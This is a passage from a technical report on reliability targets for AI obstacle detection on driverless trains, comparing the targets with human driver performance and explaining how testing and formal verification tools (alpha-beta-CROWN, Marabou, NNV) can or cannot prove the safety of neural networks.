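The two targets agree only if a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 100,000 hours. A train in service for 3,000 hours a year takes 33 years to run that long, so it could meet about one such obstacle in its working life. Zeller justifies using a percentage by noting that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles, which is a good reason to choose that unit but does not show that 1% is low enough.

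Accident records give a rough check. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, obtained a European operator's list of 921 accidents in one region over about two years. The categories include animals, branches in the overhead line and thrown stones, so this check assumes that only one accident in ten involved a dangerous obstacle, or about 46 a year. At one dangerous obstacle per 100,000 hours, the region would need about 1,500 trains running a total of 4.6 million hours a year. Most regions have far fewer trains. At least with trespassers and suicides included, dangerous obstacles are therefore probably more frequent than the 1% target assumes, which would make 1% the weaker target.

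The percentage also depends on what counts as a miss. In safe.trAIn, the miss rate is one minus recall, and recall is the share of real obstacles that the system reports. Developers often calculate recall over labelled objects in images, so a detector that first reports a person 50 m ahead counts as successful, even though a train at 80 km/h needs about 350 m to stop. Zeller says that safe.trAIn measures recall over whole scenarios and judges hits and misses against the safety function. This is the right approach, but Tagiew found no widely accepted measure that connects railway safety requirements with the figures AI developers use.

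### How well drivers detect obstacles

Requiring the system to match a human driver, as many engineers would, does not set a clear target, because estimates of how often drivers fail range from about one obstacle in a thousand to most obstacles.

The low estimates come from human reliability analysis, in which experts classify a task and look up a typical error probability. ATO-RISK applied two such methods to a driver facing an obvious obstacle. The first, from a 1993 German dissertation by Hinzen that drew on work in the nuclear industry, gave an error probability of 2 × 10⁻³, which the team halved to 10⁻³. Hinzen had deliberately set his figures high, which is cautious when an analyst relies on a person as a safeguard but allows more mistakes when the figure becomes the target for a machine. The second method, from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, gave 2.9 to 8.6 × 10⁻³. When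 it was unclear whether an object was an obstacle, the British method gave error probabilities of up to 1, while Hinzen's results were up to a hundred times lower.

These are errors per action. Thomas and Conrad instead cite an assumed human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour, which they attribute to simplistic approaches and expect to produce comparatively strict targets. The two figures agree only if a driver meets one obstacle every hour. The strict target follows only if 10⁻³ is the error rate per obstacle. A driver who meets an obstacle every 10,000 hours and fails once in a thousand times then has a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. As an hourly rate, 10⁻³ would be a hundred times higher than the loosest limit for SIL 1.

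Lahneche and colleagues instead started from accidents. Operators record collisions but rarely the obstacles that drivers avoid, so the researchers had to infer how many obstacles there were. They assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions, and that at night and in curves drivers never see one in time. Every obstacle there would then cause an accident, and the accident rate in those conditions would equal the obstacle rate. Trains did 41.55% of their running on straight track in daylight, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

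1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28.43%

with a range of 15.7 to 39.8%. Over all conditions, drivers avoid only 11.81%. If that is right, a train with no obstacle detection at all would have only about 13% more collisions than a train with a driver.

The assumptions are crude, and the range reflects only chance variation in the 611 accidents with a usable location. The researchers counted any track with a radius below 10 km as a curve. On a 10 km curve, the line of sight to a point 800 m ahead strays at most 8 m from the track, so a driver in open country can still see that point. Drivers perform better than the study suggests if they do stop in time in some of these curves, and worse if animals and fallen branches are more common at night. Four of the six researchers work at Futurail, which develops driverless trains and benefits from a low human benchmark.

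Other evidence supports the finding that drivers often see obstacles too late. Tagiew and Balaji cite Japanese accident statistics in which drivers noticed fallen trees at a median distance of 60 m and fallen rocks at 30 m. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 30 m only if it is travelling at about 23 km/h or less. But accident statistics leave out obstacles that drivers saw early enough to avoid an accident, so typical detection distances must be longer.

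Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 measurements from simulators, where 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide and appeared about 800 m ahead. The data include reaction times but not the number of cubes that drivers missed, which is needed for comparison with a 1% target. Conditions also favoured the drivers, who knew what to look for and on some routes met eight cubes in about half an hour, whereas a driver on a real railway may go years without meeting a serious obstacle.

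A German working group has been preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human performance meant to help set requirements for AI in train operation. It was still unpublished in 2025. Tagiew and Balaji cite it for the view that accident and incident records are the most realistic source of information on human performance and that human reliability analysis is the least realistic. This view favours the approach of Lahneche and colleagues over the tables used in ATO-RISK, although operators rarely publish accident and incident records.

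### Should matching the driver be enough?

A system that misses 1% of obstacles is slightly worse than a driver according to the reliability tables, in which drivers fail on 0.1 to 0.9% of obvious obstacles. It looks far better when compared with the accident records, in which drivers fail to prevent about 72% of collisions even in good visibility. But many of those obstacles appeared too late for any train to stop, so a train with a near-perfect detector would have hit them too. A fair comparison would measure how far away drivers and detectors notice the same objects in the same scenes.

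Using the driver as the standard for obstacle detection has a basis in law. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver qualifies as a reference system under the Common Safety Method. A reference system must have similar functions and interfaces to the system being assessed, and they report a consensus that ordinary colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye. Lidar and radar are harder to justify by comparison with a driver, so a supplier that adds them may have to prove safety another way, even if they help the train detect people at night.

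Demanding higher reliability can also increase overall risk. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people in British railways. A union safety officer among them said that when a line closes, people travel by car instead, which adds to the total risk that day, and that nobody discusses this. The same argument applies to a driverless service that never opens because its detector fails to meet a reliability target that no human driver could meet.

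The interviewees did not want to remove drivers, though they welcomed technology that assists them. Their caution about driverless trains is unsurprising, since Hunter and colleagues recruited them through the train drivers' union ASLEF. But they pointed out that drivers take weeks or months to learn a new route, because they must know its signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres in advance. A comparison of detection distances leaves out this knowledge. Hunter and colleagues also found that drivers and route designers judge safety in retrospect, by a line's record, and a new detector has no record to judge.

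A stronger objection is that trains using the same perception network share its weaknesses. Drivers differ, and one who misses a child today may well see the next one, but if the network fails to recognise a child in a yellow raincoat, every train in the fleet is likely to fail in the same way, even if its average performance is as good as a driver's. The average from the accident records is also a very low standard, because a supplier could match the 12% of collisions that drivers avoid with a system that works only in daylight on straight track. It would be more sensible to require at least human performance separately for each important type of obstacle and condition, and better performance where sensors make it possible, such as at night.

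None of these targets limits false alarms. A system could meet them and still stop the train needlessly, so Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a separate safety goal. Standing passengers can fall when a train brakes hard, and people go back to driving when a service keeps stopping. Suppose a detector processes ten pictures a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one picture per million. If each report triggered the brakes, the train would make a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 3,000 hours a year, would make nearly 11,000 such stops annually.

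To reduce false alarms, designers can require several images to agree before the train brakes, but at 120 km/h the train travels 33 m during each second of waiting. They can also raise the detection threshold, but the system then misses more obstacles. A target for missed obstacles therefore means little without one for false alarms, and a human benchmark should include how often drivers brake unnecessarily.

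### What testing alone can show

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is adapting scenario-based testing from the car industry to trains, as its *ATO application scenarios* describes. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the reliability target.

Suppose a detector misses a share p of obstacles. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%, testers need enough trials that a detector with p = 1% would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, they need 299 trials without a miss. If the detector misses one obstacle, they need 473 trials in total, with no other miss.

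A detector that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. For a 90% chance, it must miss no more than about one in 2,800. The supplier therefore has to build a detector with a miss rate well below 1% or run more trials.

When the target is a failure rate per hour, testers count operating hours instead. With a true failure rate λ, the chance of no dangerous failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. One train running day and night would need about 3,400 years. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and retraining the network would restart the count.

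The track would be clear for most of those hours, so they would test the detector very little. Testers can avoid nearly all of them by estimating the two parts of the hazard rate separately, the demand rate from operating records and the miss rate from staged encounters. If records showed one dangerous obstacle per 100,000 hours, 299 successful trials would support a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If they showed one per 1,000 hours, the detector could miss only one obstacle in 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 trials. Better records of obstacles and near misses would therefore do more to establish how reliable the detector must be than more hours on clear track.

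Each trial has to be a separate encounter; another picture from the same approach does not count as a new trial. The encounters must also have the same mix of distances, weather, light and obstacle types as those in service, since 299 successes with adults in daylight are almost no evidence that the system will detect children at dusk. Röhrig and Walter (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the report by the assessor TÜV Rheinland, found that safety evidence for such systems relies heavily on tests, which for complex systems can be only partly representative. Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) reports that the railway has no open, standardised datasets that adequately capture rare, safety-critical events.

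## Proving properties of a neural network: how bound-based verification works

Formal verification, unlike testing, covers every image in a stated set at once. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed sequence of simple calculations, so a program can calculate bounds on its output without running the network on each image.

### The property to prove

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a property that the output should have. The task is to show that

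for every x in X, f(x) has the property

or to find a counterexample, an input in X for which the property fails. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the same problem in reverse: the tool searches for an input in the set that leads to an unsafe output, and the property holds if there is none. For networks built from units like those described earlier, an exact answer is always possible in principle. Most tools approximate to save time.

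The set of inputs and the property must both be defined mathematically. This rules out the most obvious requirement, that the network detect every person on the track, because nobody can write a formula for all pictures that show one. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, and adds that if we had such a formula, we would probably not need the network.

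Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness. They start from one picture x₀ whose content a person has confirmed, and X contains every picture that differs from it by at most ε in each colour value:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same answer for all of these pictures. Cameras usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often give ε as a multiple of 1/255.

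Suppose x₀ shows a person crouching between the rails 300 m ahead, and ε is 2/255. Each colour value may then rise or fall by up to two levels, independently of the others. A proof would guarantee that no combination of these changes, whether from sensor noise, image compression or a slight change in the light, makes the network miss the person. Testers could never try every combination, because even an image 52 pixels square has 8,112 colour values, and five possible levels for each give about 10⁵⁶⁷⁰ images.

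The guarantee does not cover the same person after one step to the left, because moving changes some pixels completely. A network can also be robust without being correct. One that always reports a clear track is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. For a train, verification must prove that the network reports a person in every picture in the set.

### A worked example with two inputs

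Take a network with two inputs, a and b, which could be the brightness of two pixels:

y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a − b)

The rule that replaces a negative total with zero is usually called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. In this example, the system reports a person whenever y is greater than 0. At a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, y is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the system reports a person. The simplest way to check whether it still does so when each input can change by up to ε is to calculate the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Researchers call these limits interval bounds.

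| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| ReLU(2a − b) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| ReLU(a − b) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Lower limit for y | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 |

For ε = 0.1, y is at least 0.2, which proves the property. For ε = 0.2, the calculation guarantees only that y is at least −0.3, which neither proves nor disproves the property.

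The network satisfies the property at ε = 0.2, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Reaching −0.3 would require a small a to minimize the first term and a large a to maximize the second, which no single input can provide. Interval bounds don't account for both terms depending on a, because they are computed for each term separately.

A verifier can still prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second ReLU outputs a − b, so y = (2a − b) − (a − b) = a, which is at least 0.5. If a is less than b, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = 2a − b, which is at least 0.4. These two cases cover all the inputs, so the property holds for ε = 0.2.

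The property holds for every ε below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the input a = 0.367, b = 0.733 makes y zero, and the system misses the person. Interval bounds without splitting cannot prove the property once ε reaches 0.14, even though it still holds there. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that a network is unsafe, but a supplier could not use it in a safety case.

### Linear relaxation, and branch and bound

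A second way to tighten the bounds is to keep a and b in the formula for as long as possible. Only the bend in the ReLU makes this difficult. At ε = 0.2, the total 2a − b stays positive, so the first unit is decided, meaning it always passes its total on. The total a − b ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the second unit is undecided.

Linear relaxation replaces an undecided unit by straight lines that enclose it. If the total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

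ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This line joins the two ends of the bent curve. In the example it gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ 0.875(a − b) + 0.0875, and therefore

y ≥ 2a − b − 0.875(a − b) − 0.0875 = 1.125a − 0.125b − 0.0875

The right-hand side is smallest at a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, where it equals 0.4. Linear relaxation thus proves the property without splitting, and in this example its bound equals the true minimum.

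It rarely works so well in larger networks. The line is 0.0875 too high where a − b is zero. Every undecided unit adds a similar error, and the weights of later layers can magnify it. After many layers, the lower limit may again be negative even though the network is robust.

The best tools therefore combine relaxation with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. The tool first calculates a lower limit for the whole set. If the limit is too low to prove the property, the tool picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's total is negative and one where it is positive. It calculates a new limit for each case, drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. It stops when no cases are left, which completes the proof, or when it finds a counterexample.

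A network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Twenty units give about a million cases, and sixty give about 10¹⁸. No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Tools usually have fewer cases to check, because fixing the sign of one unit often decides others, and a tool can drop a whole branch as soon as its bound proves the property there. Given unlimited time, branch and bound always determines whether the property holds for a ReLU network. In practice the user sets a time limit, and some problems end without an answer.

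### Three verification tools

A team at the University of Illinois leads the development of alpha-beta-CROWN, which runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors. Alpha refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool can adjust for each undecided unit to make the final bound as tight as possible. Beta refers to the multipliers that add the sign conditions from the splits to the same calculation.

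Marabou, the successor to a 2017 solver called Reluplex, comes from automated logic. It represents the network as a system of equations and inequalities, and splits on the sign of a unit only when it cannot make progress otherwise.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, calculates the set of all outputs that the inputs can produce. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe its latest version in *NNV3*. The tool represents a set of pictures as

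x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is the original picture, each v is one way of changing it, and linear inequalities limit the amounts α. The additions and multiplications in a layer transform such a set exactly. At an undecided ReLU, NNV either splits the set in two, which keeps the result exact but can double the work each time, or encloses the result in a slightly larger set. For networks too large for either method, it offers a statistical mode based on samples.

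NNV can also let the weights vary, which matters for on-board computers that store them in rounded form. A proof about the original weights does not automatically apply to the rounded ones. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. They let the weights in one layer vary by up to 0.2% of their range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits, and proved that the network would still classify 69 of 100 images correctly, compared with 13 using an earlier method.

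### What the tools can solve

Since 2020, researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Research groups and companies, including some of the competing teams, supply the networks and properties. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of problems normally total at most six hours.

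*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with alpha-beta-CROWN first and NNV fifth. Alpha-beta-CROWN won again in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. NNV solved 59%. Marabou was not ranked in either year.

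Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, so writing a strong verifier has evidently become much easier.

The overall share isn't very informative about trains, because the problems range from sorting sentences to managing power grids. These six sets are more relevant. The results are from alpha-beta-CROWN, and the time limits are averages.

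| Task and network | Input | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | 5 numbers | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects under camera motion, up to 7.4 million parameters | 32 × 56 pixels | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Object detection, reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector | 52 × 52 pixels | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
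| Image classification, small vision transformers of up to 76,000 parameters | 32 × 32 pixels | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, up to 1.8 million parameters | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 with 138 million parameters | 224 × 224 pixels | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks, which advise pilots when to turn, are the closest to a control network for a train. Each has 300 units, and some of these properties took days to check when researchers first tried. Three tools now solve all 186 within the limit. A control network that received only a train's speed, the gradient and the distance to the next stopping point could be just as small. Engineers could then prove, for instance, that it never commands traction when the remaining distance is shorter than the braking distance. Proving that the train stops in time also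 requires a model of its movement.

The reduced YOLO network is the closest to obstacle detection. The property to be proved is that at least one box still marks the right object with a sufficient score under any permitted change to the image. This is nearly what a railway needs, and the tool proved it for 66 of 72 images. The network's input is only 52 pixels wide, but a window of that width cut from the camera image described earlier would cover about 5.5 m at a distance of 800 m, enough for one track. A small verified network could therefore check a window around the rails, provided that another component positions the window correctly.

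Computing time would not be an obstacle for a network of this size. The 1,920 small operating domains would need 576,000 test pictures, which 100 machines could process in 20 days at five minutes per picture.

No tool proved any property in the 45 traffic-sign problems, and in 36 of them alpha-beta-CROWN found an altered picture that the network misclassified. The permitted changes ranged from 1 to 15 levels per colour value. These results point to a weakness in the networks rather than the tools. Ordinary test accuracy had not revealed it, since two of the three networks classified more than 95% of the German test signs correctly.

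The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but left 77 of 200 unsolved for transformers with fewer than 76,000 parameters. Difficulty depends more on how many units the permitted changes leave undecided, and in some of the VGG-16 problems only one pixel could change. Transformers also contain curved functions that straight lines enclose less tightly than they enclose a ReLU.

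### How far to trust a result

For several sets, including the transformers, the contributors had removed pictures that a simple version of the method could verify. The remaining problems are harder than average, so the shares solved are not success rates for typical pictures. Splitting accounts for much of the success on these problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that used linear relaxation without branch and bound, found 544 proofs, against 1,982 for the winner, though it also ran without a graphics processor.

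Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. The transformer problems are a particular concern. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be better at this task, but it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The contributors had also removed nearly all pictures with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

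Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on the train rounds each result, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, the network on the train could still give a different answer. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

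The largest drawback may be lower accuracy, because networks trained to make their properties easier to prove usually make more mistakes. A 2026 benchmark used some of the best networks of this kind. One of them correctly classified 83.5% of small photographs of ten types of object, and for 66.0% of the photographs the tool could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8 levels, or 3% of the brightness range, a similar network reached 57.2% and 35.5%. An obstacle detector with these figures would be of no use on a train, even if the proofs were sound.

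### Certificates from limited slopes and from noise

Branch and bound takes minutes per picture, so engineers can only use it before the train enters service. Two other methods certify each answer by giving a distance c within which the answer cannot change. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues discuss both as options for railways.

The first method bounds how fast the network's output can change. A function has the Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. In the worked example, K is 3 because raising a and lowering b by the same small amount can change y by up to three times that amount. At the original input, y is 0.7, so it stays positive for all input changes below 0.7 / 3 ≈ 0.23. The true limit is 0.33, so the certified limit is valid but conservative.

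For an ordinary deep network, the certificate is usually too conservative to be useful. The simplest estimate of K is the product of the layers' constants, which is about a million for twenty layers with a constant of 2. Developers of Lipschitz networks therefore restrict the weights during training so that each layer, and hence the whole network, has a constant of at most 1. The certificate then follows from the network's output scores with almost no extra computation. The restriction also limits what the network can learn, which tends to reduce accuracy.

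Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest combining these certificates with deliberate attacks on the network. The largest safe distance lies between the distance the certificate guarantees and the distance at which an attack succeeds. If the certified distance for an image is too small, the system can switch to a fallback, run a slower formal method or call in a person. On a moving train, only the fallback would be fast enough.

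The second method, randomized smoothing, works with any network. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all noisy copies would give that answer, the majority answer cannot change within a distance of

c = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance here is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With σ equal to a quarter of the brightness range and p = 0.99, c is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 8,112 colour values of a picture 52 pixels square, that is less than two levels each.

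Noise this strong would probably hide a person only five pixels wide. The certificate is also only probable, because the system has to estimate p from a sample. By the same calculation as for staged encounters, if the network gave the same answer for 299 copies, that would establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. At ten pictures a second, the on-board computer would have to run the network about 3,000 times a second, and one certificate in twenty could still be unjustified.

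### When the camera moves

Limits on each colour value describe sensor noise well, but not most of what happens in front of a train. Darkening a picture by 10% lowers a white pixel by about 25 levels. A set that allowed every value to change independently by 25 levels would include the darker picture, but also many patterns that no camera would produce. The network would probably fail on some of them.

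A better input set contains only the images that the physical cause can produce. Uniform darkening multiplies every colour value by the same factor, 1 − t, with t between 0 and 0.1. Engineers can add this multiplication as a layer in front of the network and verify the result as a network with a single input, t.

Camera movement is more difficult because it shifts the picture. In the camera described earlier, one pixel corresponds to about 0.007 degrees, so a rotation of 0.04 degrees shifts the image of a person 800 m away sideways by the person's own width. Pixels at the person's edge can then change from dark to bright, which is too large a change for a small ε to cover. In the 2026 competition, the tool solved 99 of 100 camera-motion problems, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. On the railway camera, that rotation would shift the picture by about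 a thirtieth of a pixel.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, offer a method for larger movements in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign seen from two positions. The method has four steps:

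1. Work out, for each pixel in the new view, which point of the original picture it shows. This gives the pixel's brightness as a curve that depends on the camera's angle or position.
2. Divide the range of movement into sections, measure the curve at sample points in each and fit straight lines just below and just above it.
3. Calculate how far the curve could cross these lines between the samples, and shift the lines by that amount. If the error of a line changes by at most 0.5 per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, the error between two samples cannot exceed their average by more than 0.025.
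4. Pass the shifted lines to a verifier as the set X.

The lines for all pixels depend on the same few numbers that describe the camera's movement, so the verifier keeps the connection between pixels that interval bounds lose. Durand and colleagues report that their method is up to 89% faster than earlier work, with bounds up to 7% tighter. The method found systematic weaknesses in networks from the competition and practical weaknesses in a network that classifies runway images.

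The assumption that the scene is flat is reasonable for a sign or a road marking, but a person standing on the track rises above the ground and hides part of what is behind them. Proofs of this kind would therefore not cover a train's approach to a person. They could cover camera shake, because the same formula holds for scenes of any shape when the camera only rotates. A railway could use such a proof to show that vibration in the cab does not make the network stop detecting a person.

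### Proofs for railway networks

The research literature does not appear to contain a formal proof for any railway perception network. The closest plan is the Technical University of Munich's *Towards Provable Safety in Railway Video Monitoring* (2025), which proposes a student research project and contains no results.

The proposed project would divide the space of possible railway images into regions and prove that the network's output is correct for every image in each region. Students would try building regions from groups of similar images and working backwards from the required output to the inputs that produce it. On the train, a fast check would determine whether the current image lies in a verified region. If it does, the system can rely on the network; otherwise, it can raise a warning or use a fallback.

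This would remove a basic weakness of local robustness, which is that a proof about a test picture does not apply to the new pictures a train takes. But it is difficult to make the regions large enough. Suppose a region allows each colour value to change by two levels, and the camera's noise has a standard deviation of one level. Even if the scene had not changed, about 5% of the values would fall outside the region's limits, or roughly 370 of the 8,112 in a small picture. The system would therefore use its fallback almost all the time. Useful regions would have to be much larger, or match the ways railway pictures change.

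Verification has been extended to whole video sequences since the proposal noted that existing methods did not cover them. NNV can now verify networks that classify short videos, and it does so by treating all the frames as one large input. This would help trains because their cameras capture an obstacle in many successive frames, but each extra frame adds thousands of values that can change.

Other railway researchers, in the German project KI-LOK, surround the network with separate checks that work while the train is running, rather than proving properties of the network itself. Their paper, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), notes that verification methods are hard to apply to large networks in practice.

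## Why large perception models are hard to verify

The object detector that tools can now verify takes images 52 pixels wide. Detectors that find distant people need much larger images, and many of the newest are transformers or start from a model that another company trained. More computing power would solve only part of the problem, because verification also requires a mathematical statement of what the network should do, and nobody has one for detecting a person on the track.

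### Memory

A tool such as alpha-beta-CROWN needs the network's weights and its own intermediate results to fit in one graphics processor's memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread this load over two processors with 48 GB each, using two techniques from the training of large models. In tensor parallelism, each processor holds half the weights of every layer and does half the calculation. In fully sharded data parallelism, each processor stores half the weights, fetches the other half one layer at a time, and does the whole calculation for that layer.

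| Network | Technique | Peak memory, one processor | Peak memory, each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 units | Tensor parallelism | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Four layers, 8,192 units wide | Fully sharded | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Digit classifier with branch and bound | Fully sharded | 1.537 GB | 1.541 GB |
| Larger photo classifier (ResNet) | Fully sharded | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

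The network in the first row has about 1.07 billion weights but only one hidden layer, so it represents a detector poorly. In deeper networks, this version of tensor parallelism has to use interval bounds for some layers. On a network with six layers of 256 units, this shifted the output bounds by more than 700, making them useless. The fully sharded version gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor, but it saves memory only if the weights account for most of the memory used.

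The weights take up very little memory in branch and bound. The tool stores an adjustable slope for each unit in every subproblem, and it works on thousands of subproblems at once. For the digit classifier, the weights occupy 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. A vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters, or 0.3 MB of weights, needed 1 GB on each processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore want to divide the slopes among processors next. They give no running times.

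Larger images require much more memory. The first layer of VGG-16, a common basis for detectors, calculates 64 values for every pixel, or 67 million units for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Storing one four-byte slope per unit, this layer alone could need 268 MB for one subproblem and 1.1 TB for 4,096 of them. More processors could supply the memory, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so in the worst case twice as many processors can handle only one more undecided unit in the same time.

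### Attention layers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. An attention layer then mixes information between patches. From each patch's list it calculates a query q, a key k and a value v, and combines them as follows, apart from a scaling factor:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

wᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + … + e^(sᵢₙ))

outputᵢ = wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ

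The score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant patch j is to patch i. The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of all the values.

A ReLU has one input and one bend, so splitting it into a negative and a positive case leaves two straight pieces and no error. An attention score is a product of quantities that both depend on the image, so its graph is curved everywhere. If two factors each range from −1 to 1, even the tightest flat-sided enclosure of their product is off by up to 1. Splitting both ranges in half creates four cases with an error of up to 0.25 each, and further splitting reduces the error but never removes it.

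Bounding each attention share separately loses more precision. If 196 patches start with equal scores that can each vary by 0.5 either way, and every patch has the value 1, the output is always exactly 1 because the shares add up to 1. Interval bounds ignore this constraint and give an output range of 0.37 to 2.7. Better relaxations recover some of the lost precision, but any remaining error enters the next layer's queries, keys and values for every patch. In a convolutional network, by contrast, a change in one corner of the image at first affects only its neighbourhood.

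The number of scores also grows with the square of the number of patches. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition divide a 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 or 16 patches, so each calculation has at most a few hundred scores. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image divided into patches 16 pixels wide has 4,096 patches and about 17 million scores per calculation.

The competition's contributors had already simplified these networks to make them verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report that they used few layers and replaced a normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only 60 to 62% of small photographs correctly. They have up to 76,000 parameters, while the standard base-size vision transformer has about 86 million. The developers of the NeuralSAT verifier published work in 2026 on verifying large GPT language models, so the size of the competition networks is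 not a fixed limit.

Lipschitz certificates rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and this limit is also hard to establish for transformers. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from Alstom and the French railway SNCF, excluded transformer detectors because nobody has yet solved this problem for attention.

### Missing specifications

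According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), researchers can verify only one property of deep-learning object detectors, local robustness, so proofs still start from known images.

A supplier can still attempt such proofs on a sample of scenes. By the same calculation as for staged encounters, if the proof succeeds for all 299 randomly chosen scenes, the supplier can be 95% confident that it would succeed for at least 99% of such scenes. This is a stronger result than 299 passed tests, because each proof covers many variations of a picture, but the sample must still represent the line.

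Researchers are trying to verify networks on larger and more realistic sets of images. Durand and colleagues tested their camera-movement method on classifiers for small photographs. They proved 57 to 73% of cases robust when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which rotates the image, but only 2 to 10% when it tilted up or down by the same amount. On a traffic-sign network they proved 0% robust for every movement they tried, and modelling the movement accurately does not help if the network is not robust to it.

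Partly hidden objects are another realistic case. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) studies networks that locate specific points on an aircraft in an image. The researchers added one to four objects to each image. When the objects covered only background, the share of cases that could be proved hardly changed. When they covered part of the aircraft, it fell quickly with each added object. A person partly hidden behind a signal post presents the same difficulty.

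One set of competition problems comes closer to what a railway needs. A network called the generator draws a road scene from five numbers. One sets the distance to a vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network uses the image to estimate that distance, and the verification tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance requested for every permitted combination of the five numbers. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. For a railway, the property could be that the detector reports a person in every image the generator can draw of someone 200 to 210 m ahead.

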